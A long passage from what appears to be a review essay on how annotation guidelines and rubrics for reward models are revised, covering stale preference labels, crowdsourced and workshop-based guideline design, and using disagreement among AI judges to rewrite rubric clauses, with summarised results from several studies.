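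| Labels in training | Share choosing A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | 90% | +2.20 |
| Four old for every new | 76% | +1.15 |
| Equal numbers | 55% | +0.20 |
| Three old for every four new | 50% | 0 |
| One old for every nine new | 27% | −0.99 |
| New only | 20% | −1.39 |

With 9,000 old labels of this kind, a developer would need 12,000 new ones just to reach a tie. Late notice makes this worse. If a third of the annotators never see the revised rule and still choose A 90% of the time, A gets about 43% of the votes in the new labels, and B's lead there shrinks from 1.39 to 0.27 before the developer adds any old labels.

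The vote counts are invented, and the calculation assumes that both batches cover the same pair or very similar pairs, that every label counts equally, that the reward model fits the proportions exactly, and that it has no information about which rule an annotator followed. A real reward model also learns from many other comparisons, which could raise or lower either answer's score. If the developer first reduced each group of ten votes to a majority verdict, equal numbers of old and new verdicts would produce a tie.

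A developer can revise the guidelines and still fail to train the change into the model. To prevent this, it has to drop the old labels, redo them, or mark them and use the marks in training. Otherwise it needs enough new labels to outweigh them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including the criterion that annotators applied. They proved that, under idealized conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. This average covers all the labels, whatever instructions the annotators were given.

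They also tested the effect on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, the helpfulness model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model.

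A developer that switched from the first instruction to the second but kept all its labels could expect a similar compromise. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic deliberately collected both kinds of labels and a chatbot needs both qualities. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary requests.

### Dropping, redoing or marking old labels

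Dropping the old labels is quick, but the developer loses whatever other information they contained. Tseng and colleagues accept discarding as one option after a modification. Greene rates vendors "Unacceptable" if they discard flawed data when they could correct it, because discarding it can introduce bias. Labels that followed the old referral rule were not flawed when annotators made them, but dropping them could still leave the project short of medical comparisons.

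Redoing the labels is the most thorough remedy. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) advises anyone who changes a guideline late in a project to correct all the earlier data. One interviewee in the driving study described adding a new property and sending finished batches back to annotators for correction. The expense is a serious obstacle, especially when a rule affects only a few items in each batch.

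*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label. When a guideline changes, the developer may then be able to redo only the labels that depended on it. In the burn example, these would be the comparisons that annotators decided by the referral rule. The record might also reveal a dissenting vote, because an annotator who chose B in protest would have no rule to cite.

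Version numbers are less precise but easier to collect. Mercor recommends linking each finished task to the version of the instructions that the annotator used. It warns that without this link, a developer may train on "off-policy, old data" or penalize annotators for mistakes that were not mistakes at the time. Such penalties matter to annotators whose pay or job depends on their error rate. Greene reserves the top grade for vendors that deliver the version number with every label. A research head in the driving study also wanted to know "which batch followed which version of the rules", and said his team had been unable to trace problems back to a version.

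During the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues changed the descriptive fields on the labeling form, so some requests have no entry for some fields. The priorities changed too. The contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This change probably left no trace in the data, because a ranking looks the same whichever criterion came first. Anyone who later combined the two sets would need a separate record to tell them apart. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, found no mention of such priorities in OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4 and its later work.

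Marks only help if the developer uses them to filter out labels made under old versions, give those labels less weight, or show the reward model which rule applied. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) showed the reward model the rule for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Annotators saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The reward model for rules then received the text of the rule and the conversation. If DeepMind had later revised one rule, it could have found the labels for that rule without touching the rest. Annotators also chose the response they thought best, but those choices weren't tied to a particular rule.

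A developer with no marks can still look for signs of mixed criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets. Such a drop can alert a developer to a problem, but it does not show which labels followed the current rule, and ordinary disagreement among annotators could produce a similar pattern.

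OpenAI has also tried keeping detailed rules out of the preference labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers blamed vague instructions, and noted that fixing such problems often means relabeling data or collecting more. Instead, they broke their safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as whether a refusal contained judgmental language. An AI judge estimated how likely each statement was to be true of an answer, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward model's score.

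With this method, researchers can change a statement and refit the weights on machine-written examples. Mu and colleagues hand-labeled only 518 answers to tune the judge's instructions. But the ordinary reward model still contributes to the total, so any preference it learned from old labels remains. If that model scored answer A 2.20 higher than answer B, the new rule would have to favor B by more than 2.20 to reverse the order. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policy, and leave the process of reaching agreement outside the scope of their work. Their method would still weaken one practical argument against accepting an annotator's dispute, that thousands of labels would have to be replaced.

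## Workflows in which annotators help write the guidelines

Chat rooms and clarification trackers only work if annotators raise problems on top of their normal work. Some researchers have instead made commenting on the instructions part of the job. Annotators look for unclear cases, suggest new wording or discuss the categories with one another, and the results can go into the guidelines.

Most of these designs come from crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a "requester" posts small tasks, writes the instructions, and decides whether to accept the work. Workers earn a few cents per task. The experiments used tasks like labeling pictures and looking up facts, so they are only indirect evidence about tasks in which annotators compare chatbot answers.

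### A loop for trusted annotators

An older method gives annotators more authority. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, attribute it to the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organization that produces language datasets. Once there is a preliminary guideline, the work proceeds in a loop:

1. Annotators label part of the data under the current guideline.
2. They review corner cases and disagreements, reread the relevant rules and agree on how to resolve each case.
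3. The resolutions go into the guideline.
4. The cycle begins again.

The annotators in this loop settle the cases themselves, which OpenAI's and IBM's annotators could not do. Pradhan and colleagues do not say who writes the new text or what happens when the annotators cannot agree.

The review, like a search for confusion, could miss a rule that everyone dislikes but applies in the same way. The annotator in the burn example would probably have to vote against the referral rule to get it discussed, but the discussion would include people who can change how the guideline treats such cases. Under OpenAI's agreement thresholds, the same vote would have counted against her.

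The drawback is that long discussions among trusted annotators are expensive. Pradhan and colleagues wanted a cheaper version for crowdsourcing, where annotators usually work alone and the requester sees only their labels.

### Searching for unclear cases before labeling starts

The simplest approach would be to ask annotators for comments, but earlier researchers had mixed results with this. According to Pradhan and colleagues, a 2008 project received many unhelpful remarks when it made comments compulsory, and so made them optional. Their own workflow asks for something more specific, in three stages:

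- **Find.** Annotators see a draft instruction, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search Google Images for pictures that it does not settle. They upload a picture with a short tag that names the problem, such as "toy dog". The requester supplies one example in advance, because annotators in early trials found the request confusing.
- **Resolve.** The requester looks through the pictures and marks each one as a yes, marks it as a no, or leaves it out. The software adds the chosen pictures and their tags to the instructions.
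- **Label.** Annotators label the data under the expanded instructions. The requester checks a sample and, if the quality is too low, goes back to the first stage.

Annotators find and name the unclear cases, but only the requester resolves them. In the experiments, Pradhan and colleagues played the requester. They also barred annotators from doing more than one task, so the people who found the unclear pictures never worked under the instructions they had helped improve.

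Annotators found more valid examples of ambiguity when they could see what others had already found. Of the 15 pictures submitted under each arrangement, 14 were valid when annotators could see earlier finds, compared with 9 when they could not. The number of useful examples differed much less, with 5 when earlier finds were visible and 4 when they were not.

Some finds surprised the researchers. One annotator submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until they realized he was a television personality known as Dog the Bounty Hunter. Another tagged a Chihuahua as a "toy dog". The researchers had thought only of children's toys. When they learned that the term also covers small breeds, they added a question to the study, which gave this annotator unusual influence over what later annotators judged.

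### Results on six image tasks

To test the workflow, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings, which made six tasks. Annotators saw the question but not the intended meaning. Some saw no examples, some saw random examples, and the rest saw unclear cases that the requester had resolved, presented as pictures, tags or both. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

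| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Resolved cases: pictures | Resolved cases: tags | Resolved cases: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals often confused with dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
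| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Average accuracy across the six tasks was 72% without examples, 78% with random examples and 89% with the tags alone. Tags worked better than pictures in every task, perhaps because a single picture does not always make the general point clear. The gains were largest where the intended meaning was hard to guess, and there was little room for improvement where most annotators guessed it anyway, as with stuffed toys.

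The averages probably overstate the benefit for ordinary data, because Pradhan and colleagues deliberately included many difficult pictures in the 40-picture test and found some of them through the same kind of search. They report no significance tests, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A more basic limitation is that answers count as correct only when they match what the requester intended. In the second task, the imagined requester is training a system to avoid animals and wants wolves and foxes to count as dogs. With random examples, annotators gave the intended answer for these animals only 14.8% of the time. Most annotators probably recognized the animals and answered the question as written. Pradhan and colleagues suggest instead that annotators needed to know more about the differences between species, but an annotator who mistook a wolf for a dog would have answered yes,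 as the requester intended.

The figure rose to 74.1% with tags. The instructions had become clearer, and annotators followed them. More votes would not have achieved this, because the majority was usually wrong on the ambiguous pictures in this task, even with nine annotators per picture. An annotator might have suggested asking "Is there an animal in this image?" instead, but the workflow lets annotators submit only a picture and a tag.

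### Three earlier designs

In an earlier design, *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017), requesters tried out a draft of each new task on three to seven annotators, who did a small sample and then left open-ended comments. The requester used the comments to revise the task.

Seven experienced requesters each revised three tasks with annotators' help. Gaikwad and colleagues then ran the original and revised versions with randomly assigned annotators. Requesters who did not know which version had produced which results preferred those from the revised version 51 times and those from the original 31 times. This is good evidence that unclear instructions cause some of the poor work that requesters blame on annotators.

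However, the requesters could not have accepted an objection to a task's aim, because they had received a description of each task and a set of correct answers to reproduce. Nearly half of the comments concerned the interface. One annotator asked, "40min for 0.03$?", a rate of less than 5 cents an hour. Gaikwad and colleagues categorized this comment under "Others", along with one that praised the instructions.

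*WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) let annotators change the instructions while they worked. An annotator who noticed a problem could edit the instructions directly or post a question with her best guess at the answer. In one version, she waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct her guess. In another, she kept working, and her guess applied to all other annotators unless the requester later overruled it.

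Accuracy was about 63% when the requester confirmed the guesses, about 40% when annotators went ahead without waiting, and 39% when they had no way to ask or edit.

The version without waiting gave annotators the most direct power over instructions in any of these experiments, and it hardly improved the results. But this is weak evidence of how well annotators would write rules on first aid. Manam and Quinn planted 65 ambiguities in 34 tasks, such as a request for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie". They acted as the requesters, so the correct answer was whatever they had in mind. Annotators received a bonus of 10 cents for a guess that matched the requester's intention and 5 cents for a relevant one that did not. The smaller bonus protects annotators who guess wrong, but the larger one encourages annotators to write the rule they think the requester wants, even if they would prefer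 a different one.

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) collects annotators' suggestions in a more organized way. Annotators first label items under the draft instructions, and the software picks out items that seem confusing, for example because annotators disagreed. A second group judges whether the instructions allow more than one correct answer for each of these items. Those who think so write a clarifying rule and say how the requester should label items of that kind. The others write a test question, which the requester can later use to train and screen new annotators.

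The software groups the suggested rules by topic and shows them to the requester. It discards the annotators' decisions about how to label the items, because Bragg and colleagues hold that only the requester can make those decisions. They asked annotators for them only to make the form feel more natural.

Eleven people tried Sprout as requesters, and most preferred it to sorting the items themselves. On one of two tasks, two experts rated instructions written with Sprout higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11 for each expert). The ratings did not differ on the other task. One requester wanted to start without the annotators' comments so that they would not bias her idea of the task. That is a reasonable way to clarify what she wants, but she would then see the annotators' views only after settling on an aim.

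It is hard to tell how often requesters do anything similar. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, a 2023 review of published research, found that improving the instructions was a stated reason for a pilot in 14 cases (8.2%). Researchers asked for open-ended feedback and ideas in 10 cases (5.8%). The review also found that researchers often mentioned improving a task through repeated trials without describing what they did. Some annotators' suggestions may therefore have changed instructions without leaving a public record.

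### Workshops in which participants questioned the categories

A more recent project gave annotators a say in the categories. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues held workshops on news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender (*Reimagining Data Work*, 2026). Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, including activists, journalists and researchers. They labeled good and bad reporting practices in news articles, partly to explore whether AI tools could help journalists cover such killings more responsibly.

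The researchers drafted the first list of categories from existing reporting guidelines and presented it as a starting point. At the first workshop, 50 participants split into small groups to read articles, label them and discuss the labels. Follow-up workshops had 31 participants in Spanish and 14 in English. Afterwards, 28 people kept labeling articles on their own, with a group chat and a weekly meeting where they could raise problems with the categories.

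After the first workshop, participants' comments led the researchers to extend the task to cover images as well as text. The researchers also added categories that participants had proposed, such as the use of the passive voice to excuse a perpetrator.

Later discussions changed how participants understood the existing categories. One group in the Spanish workshop read a Cuban article that mentioned "several machete blows" in its account of a killing in a poor settlement. One participant had labeled this sensationalism. Another argued that naming the weapon also marks poor communities as violent, since reports about richer perpetrators often treat weapons differently. This persuaded the first participant, who proposed that the definition of "othering", or presenting people as alien, should cover such details. In the English workshop, a European group found that "sensationalism" described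 a report's tone but not its amount of violent detail, and argued for a separate label.

Participants raised disputes and proposals as well as queries. They could say that a category was wrong or incomplete without first claiming that it was unclear, and they could also question the purpose of the labels. When they discussed possible tools, some worried that AI would make stories more alike or introduce false information. One thought that the process might teach people enough about news coverage to make the AI system unnecessary.

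Some disagreements had no single solution. For example, participants differed on whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers held the next workshops in separate languages and aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a practical agreement good enough for a particular context, rather than taking a majority vote. This went better in the Spanish workshops, where most participants came from Latin America, than in the English ones, where they came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya.

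The researchers still controlled the final text. They analyzed the discussion transcripts and revised the categories themselves. They do not describe a step where participants approved the result. One participant in a Mexican group suggested a separate category for stigma based on occupation, but Gao and colleagues do not report whether they adopted it. Participants who kept labeling could at least see the new version and object again.

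Even in this unusually open project, the researchers also set the pay. The first workshop was unpaid, and participants in the later ones received $60, or $100 if they led a group. People who labeled articles on their own received $40, plus up to $150 depending on how many they labeled. The researchers considered asking participants how to set the pay for individual labeling. They decided against it because budgets and administrative rules left little to decide, and they did not want to burden people with a consultation that could change nothing.

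The participants' changes made it into a dataset. The 28 people who continued labeled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total, counting an article once for each person who labeled it. Gao and colleagues were still testing technical approaches with the data and report no tool in use. The project therefore shows that participants can change the categories in a dataset, but not yet that such changes affect a working AI system.

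The participants also differed from most paid annotators. Many came through an existing network of activists and researchers, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. They had chosen the topic and could leave without losing their main income. Vendor annotators, who depend on the work and on the client's approval, might say much less in the same discussions.

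### A clear rule that an annotator rejects

The annotator in the burn example understands the referral rule but disagrees with it, and most of the crowdsourcing designs would handle her objection poorly.

Sprout might not pick out her case, because nine out of ten annotators agree on it. If it did, she would have to say on the form whether the item has more than one correct answer under the instructions, and the honest answer would be no. She would then have to write a test question with the correct answer, which the requester could use to screen out people who don't follow the referral rule. To reach the box for suggesting a change, she would have to claim that a clear rule was ambiguous.

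In Pradhan and colleagues' workflow, she could submit answer B as an unclear case with the tag "first aid before referral". If the requester marked it as a no, the guideline would contain an explicit example against her position. Gaikwad and colleagues' comment box would at least let her state her objection in her own words. With Manam and Quinn's editing tool, she could replace the rule for everyone until the requester noticed, although annotators were instructed to guess what the requester wanted.

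All four designs treat the requester's aim as fixed and use annotators to express it more clearly. This makes sense for the dog pictures, because whether a wolf should count depends on what the requester needs, and an annotator has little basis for overruling that. But advice about burns affects other people, and the annotator may know more about their situation than the requester does. If the requester has chosen a bad aim, clearer instructions will only make annotators follow it more consistently.

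An unclear case can still make a requester think again. Bragg and colleagues point out that requesters often miss the nuances of their own task at first, and the Chihuahua shows how one odd example can reveal a meaning they had overlooked. The annotator could therefore use a search for unclear cases to draw attention to the rule. But the form would have no space for her to explain the larger problem, so she would have to rely on the requester to see it.

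In a workshop like those Gao and colleagues ran, an annotator who objects to a referral rule could explain that some users live a day's journey from a clinic, and others could respond. The group might agree on a different rule for places with poor access to health care. A developer could then keep the referral rule elsewhere, provided that the annotators and the reward model were both given the rule that applied to each conversation.

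### Cost and scale

Workshops take much longer than the crowdsourcing designs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a small team could define a task by itself, outsource it and finish in a week, while a participatory version might take months. Holding separate workshops in Spanish and English doubled the organizing work, and the researchers were still considering whether they could run one in Portuguese. They also had trouble paying people in many countries, with some payments arriving late and researchers having to advance some of the money themselves.

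The workshops cost far more than Sprout. For each of its two tasks, Sprout collected comments from three annotators on each of 300 items. At 5 cents per comment, this came to $45 for the image task, before any platform fees, and each requester then spent 18 minutes on the instructions. At the rates Gao and colleagues give, payments to workshop participants would have totaled less than $10,000. The greater expense was probably six researchers' time over most of a year. A developer that only wants clearer wording has little reason to choose the workshops, especially now that language models can also suggest clarifications.

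Participation also burdens the participants. Reading about killings is distressing, and not everyone who wants to comment on the categories wants to label dozens of articles. Gao and colleagues argue that more involvement is not always better, so they let people choose between attending a workshop, leading a group, contributing articles and continuing to label. This makes the burden more manageable, but the people with the most free time may end up with the most influence.

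They answer the objection about scale by arguing that AI development should put less weight on efficiency and standardization. This will persuade people who share their aims, but it doesn't help a company that needs tens of thousands of comparisons by a fixed date.

A guideline is far smaller than the dataset that annotators produce with it, so a developer doesn't have to discuss every comparison. It could hold a workshop on the few rules that annotators dispute, then use the revised guideline for thousands of labels. The Linguistic Data Consortium's loop is similar, because annotators label only part of the data before they review the rules. An early discussion could also save the developer from having to replace old labels.

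Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which annotators gave reasons for their answers and then reconsidered them in light of opposing arguments. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same budget on more labels improved it more. Developers could therefore argue for buying more labels instead of involving annotators in writing the guidelines. That argument is strong when everyone accepts the question and the only problem is careless or mistaken answers, but much weaker when annotators object to the question itself.

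The results of even a small workshop depend on who attends. A developer would need to hear from people who live far from a clinic to learn what is wrong with the referral rule, but some of them may already have failed the agreement test.

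## Rubric changes prompted by disagreement among experts and AI judges

In the crowdsourcing designs, people searched for cases that the instructions did not settle. Researchers now also use language models for this. Several AI judges apply the same rubric to the same material, and the clauses they disagree on become candidates for revision. This costs far less than a workshop and doesn't require anyone to complain first. In some versions, experts decide how to resolve the disputed cases, while in another, a model rewrites the rubric without human guidance on those cases.

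The method depends on the rubric being the source of the disagreement, which is not always the case. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with experts on 100 samples and found the judges systematically stricter about whether an answer met a rubric item, probably because they treated partly met items differently. The judges may have been too rigid, or the rubric may not have explained how to handle such items. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found more disagreement on criteria that called for critical analysis (27.9%) than on criteria overall (21.5%), but they caution that this does not show that rewriting such criteria would help.

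### Sorting disagreements by cause

In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Ant Group method for training models on mathematical and medical questions, experts look for the cause of a disagreement before changing anything. Practising physicians wrote 50 general criteria for medical answers, and doctoral students wrote 103 for mathematics. For each question, language models select the relevant criteria and turn them into a rubric. An AI judge scores answers against the rubric, and experts inspect samples of the results.

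The expert first asks whether the rubric can sensibly be applied to the answer, and whether it is sound. Only then does she compare her score with the judge's and confirm or override it. If the rubric is at fault, she records a change to the rubric or to the criterion behind it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with four constructed cases:

| Answer being judged | Judge's score | Expert's score | Cause | Remedy |
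|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $8 to a $60 price for an 8% tax | 0 | 0 | The answer is wrong | Confirm the score |
| Solves 2(x − 3) = 10 correctly, without expanding the brackets | 0.5 | 1 | The judge was too rigid about showing steps | Override the score |
| "Proves" a claim about all integers with three examples | 1 | 0 | The rubric asked for examples | Rewrite the rubric for this question |
| Scales a recipe correctly in a few words | 0.7 | 1 | A criterion demanded at least three calculation steps | Revise the criterion |

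In the proof case, the judge correctly applied a rubric that allowed examples to count as proof. An expert who only overrode the score would fix that one result but leave the rubric unchanged. A panel of judges might not reveal the fault either, because every judge that followed the rubric would pass the answer.

The same sorting would determine how much the burn annotator's objection changes. If experts attribute her preference for answer B to a judge's error, they will correct the judge and keep the referral rule. If they rewrite the rubric for that one question, the models may produce the same rule again for a question about a snakebite. To make a general change, the experts have to revise the source criteria or their weights. The physicians' list already includes first-aid guidance and the accessibility of resources, so she might only need to persuade the experts that these matter more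 in such cases.

An annotator who objects would still need an expert to classify her objection correctly, and Wang and colleagues describe no way to appeal. They also don't report how often each kind of problem arose. Models trained with their rubrics did better than models trained with rubrics written separately for each question (50.54 against 47.27 on a set of HealthBench questions), but this compares two ways of building rubrics and doesn't test whether sorting the disagreements helped.

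Experts' changes to the source criteria take effect only between training runs. During a run, the system counts how often the model fails each criterion, and these counts would be meaningless if the criterion changed halfway through. The system records each training step in which the model fails a criterion in at least 75% of its uses and that criterion is among the eight worst. After eight such steps, the system can pause and train the model on answers written to satisfy that criterion.

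However, a faulty criterion could trigger extra training. Under the recipe rule, good short answers would keep failing, and the system might treat their brevity as a weakness to correct. An expert who noticed the fault would have to wait for the next run or persuade the developer to stop the current one.

### Models choose what the experts see

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among models to decide where experts should spend their time. Two education experts had developed a codebook, or labeling guideline, with 29 labels, plus "none", for what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. Over six months they labeled transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook.

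The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each utterance with normalized entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here *p* is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over all the labels chosen, and *n* is the number of models. With six models, D is 0 when all choose the same label, 0.25 when five choose one label and the sixth chooses another, 0.39 when they split evenly between two labels, and 1 when each chooses a different label.

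The experts then took part in three workflows: editing revisions that a model had drafted from the disagreements, answering a model's questions about the boundaries between labels, and labeling contested utterances and explaining their choices in writing. In the last two, a model used their input to revise the codebook. The researchers tested each version by having the six models label 4,032 other utterances and comparing the results with the experts' labels.

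| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labeled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' final version after six months | About 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

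The model alone could find contested boundaries, but it had no information about which side the experts considered correct. The experts' judgments and reasons helped much more than asking them to approve or edit the model's draft, which added little. This is encouraging for annotators who can explain an objection but don't want to draft a rule.

The comparison with the final codebook is less impressive than it looks. The experts spent 2.8 hours on contested cases after they had finished the six-month project, so the workflow benefited from their earlier discussion. They had also created the test labels themselves. The final codebook was written by people, and the test measured how well models could follow it. The model could revise 24 labels in the most successful workflow, compared with 12 in some of the others. The study covers only two experts on one project.

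Choosing cases by disagreement can also miss shared errors, because if all six models misapply a rule in the same way, D is zero and the case is unlikely to reach an expert. Accuracy fell as the models disagreed more, so disagreement is a reasonable guide to difficult cases. But even for the ten labels with the least disagreement, the initial codebook's F1 score, which combines the rates of missed and false labels, was only 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

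The models may also disagree about different things than people do, as the much smaller models in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study did. For example, annotators who live near a clinic could disagree with those who live far away about the referral rule, while every model applies it the same way.

### Approval of a proposed change

Another system, *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), gives the expert control over the final wording. Users review a model's labels and comment on its mistakes in their own words. The system turns the comments into proposed changes to the model's instructions, shows them beside the current text, and saves only those the user approves.

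This would protect the burn annotator from an edit that doesn't address her objection, but only if she had approval rights. If the system proposed only to make first-aid steps acceptable, she could then reject the wording before it affected any labels. The system is for experts who run their own projects. Yuan and colleagues did not conduct a user study, so they do not show how well people catch bad proposals.

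Their experiments do show that revised instructions can fit one coder much better than another, depending on whose judgments guide the revision. Two trained coders had labeled how intimate people's messages to AI companions were, and agreed only 34.8% of the time. The researchers revised the instructions separately with each coder's labels, then tested both versions on 35 messages that both coders had labeled. The version based on the first coder's labels matched her 75.2% of the time and the second coder 41.0%. The other version matched the second coder 71.4% of the time and the first 51.4%.

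A developer who adopted either version would be settling a dispute between the coders. Both versions could still pass for a clarification, since each made the model more consistent with someone's understanding of "intimacy". The percentages are imprecise because there were so few messages, but the pattern held on average over three runs.

### Rewriting contested clauses without human labels

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested what happens when nobody tells the model which reading is right. They used five judges: three Claude models from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. A separate copy of Opus 5.5, one of the three Claude models, acted as editor.

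The editor splits a rubric into separate clauses, unless the benchmark already provides them. Each judge then marks whether each item in a development set passes or fails each clause. Five judges form ten pairs, so a three-to-two split means six of the ten pairs disagree. The procedure ranks the clauses by how often pairs disagree and selects the worst, up to five or half of those in each part of the rubric. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the disputed items and the judges' explanations. It can also attach examples that all five judges passed or all five failed.

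The procedure uses no human ratings. The researchers used them only afterwards, to check the results on three benchmarks: SummEval (news summaries rated by experts), HealthBench (medical conversations with physicians' verdicts) and USR Topical-Chat (rated dialogues). The evaluation took 129,770 requests to the judges and cost about $237, so the procedure is cheap enough for a developer to run routinely.

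Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, whichever clause it changes. Han and Kim therefore had the same editor rewrite 23 clauses that the procedure had selected and, as a control, 23 chosen at random from the rest. If contested clauses are the right ones to edit, rewriting them should raise agreement more than rewriting the random ones.

They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

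α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The version they used treats scores of 1 and 5 on a five-point scale as further apart than 4 and 5. On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, so disagreement among the judges fell from about 42% of the level expected by chance to about 35%. Alpha is calculated only from the judges' scores, so judges that share a misreading can still achieve a high alpha.

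The table shows the planned comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is measured differently on each benchmark, so the agreement values cannot be compared between rows.

| Benchmark | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
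| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the procedure identified clauses that the AI judges interpreted differently, and rewriting them increased agreement among the judges. Random edits barely improved agreement. But the study detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts.

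The other two benchmarks gave null results. On USR, alpha rose by less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the minimum for an effect. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell, but the drop was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests. The procedure had edited only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the evaluated items, so a large effect there was unlikely.

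On all three benchmarks, the judges agreed slightly less with people after edits to contested clauses than after random edits. Every interval included zero, so this is only a hint that the edits to contested clauses changed the rubric in the wrong direction.

Han and Kim suggest that the editor may resolve an ambiguous clause with a reading the annotators did not have in mind. Suppose the judges split over whether answer B satisfies the referral rule. The editor could add that an answer fails if treatment comes before the referral, or that it passes if a referral appears anywhere. Either addition might make the judges agree, but their scores don't show which one the annotators would accept, or whether the annotators think the rule should exist.

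Under one HealthBench criterion, any response that asks the user for more information fails. In the preliminary checks, the AI judges Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly passed a response that consisted entirely of such a question. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but its verdict was a pass, probably because the criterion was phrased in the negative.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found the same gap on a larger panel. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compared 42 judges with people on two Indic benchmarks in eight languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level among people. Most of this gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. Agreement among judges may therefore be better evidence that a sum is correct than that medical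 advice is helpful.

### How far the null results go

Han and Kim committed their hypotheses and tests to a version-controlled file before the evaluation, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. But they registered the plan themselves, so no outside registry can confirm what it contained or when they wrote it. They promise to release the code and scores. They disclose several later changes to the plan, such as replacing one judge and relaxing a preliminary check that another judge had failed. These changes came before the evaluation, and there is no sign that they favoured a particular result. The paper is a preprint, so it may contain errors that peer review would catch.

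Three of the five judges and the editor came from the same family of models. The editor's wording may be unusually easy for those judges to follow, which could inflate the gain in alpha. The study also does not show that agreement with experts stayed the same, because the interval for SummEval ranges from a decline of 0.037 to an improvement of 0.021.

For future work, Han and Kim recommend that developers use disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then consult a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This fits the results of the tutoring study, where a model's revisions helped only once experts had explained their judgments. But the original instructions cannot settle a dispute with an annotator who objects to them.

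### Agreement and the annotator's objection

In a 2025 case study of automated guideline improvement, guidelines written by a language model raised agreement from 0.593 to 0.84. The gain suggests that the new guidelines were easier to apply consistently, but it does not on its own show that the labels were correct or that the new guidelines still captured what the old ones were meant to.

A developer could get near-perfect agreement on the burn example with the rule "Prefer the shorter answer." All ten annotators would choose A, including the one who objects to rewarding it. The rule would leave her less room to dissent without making her complaint any less valid.

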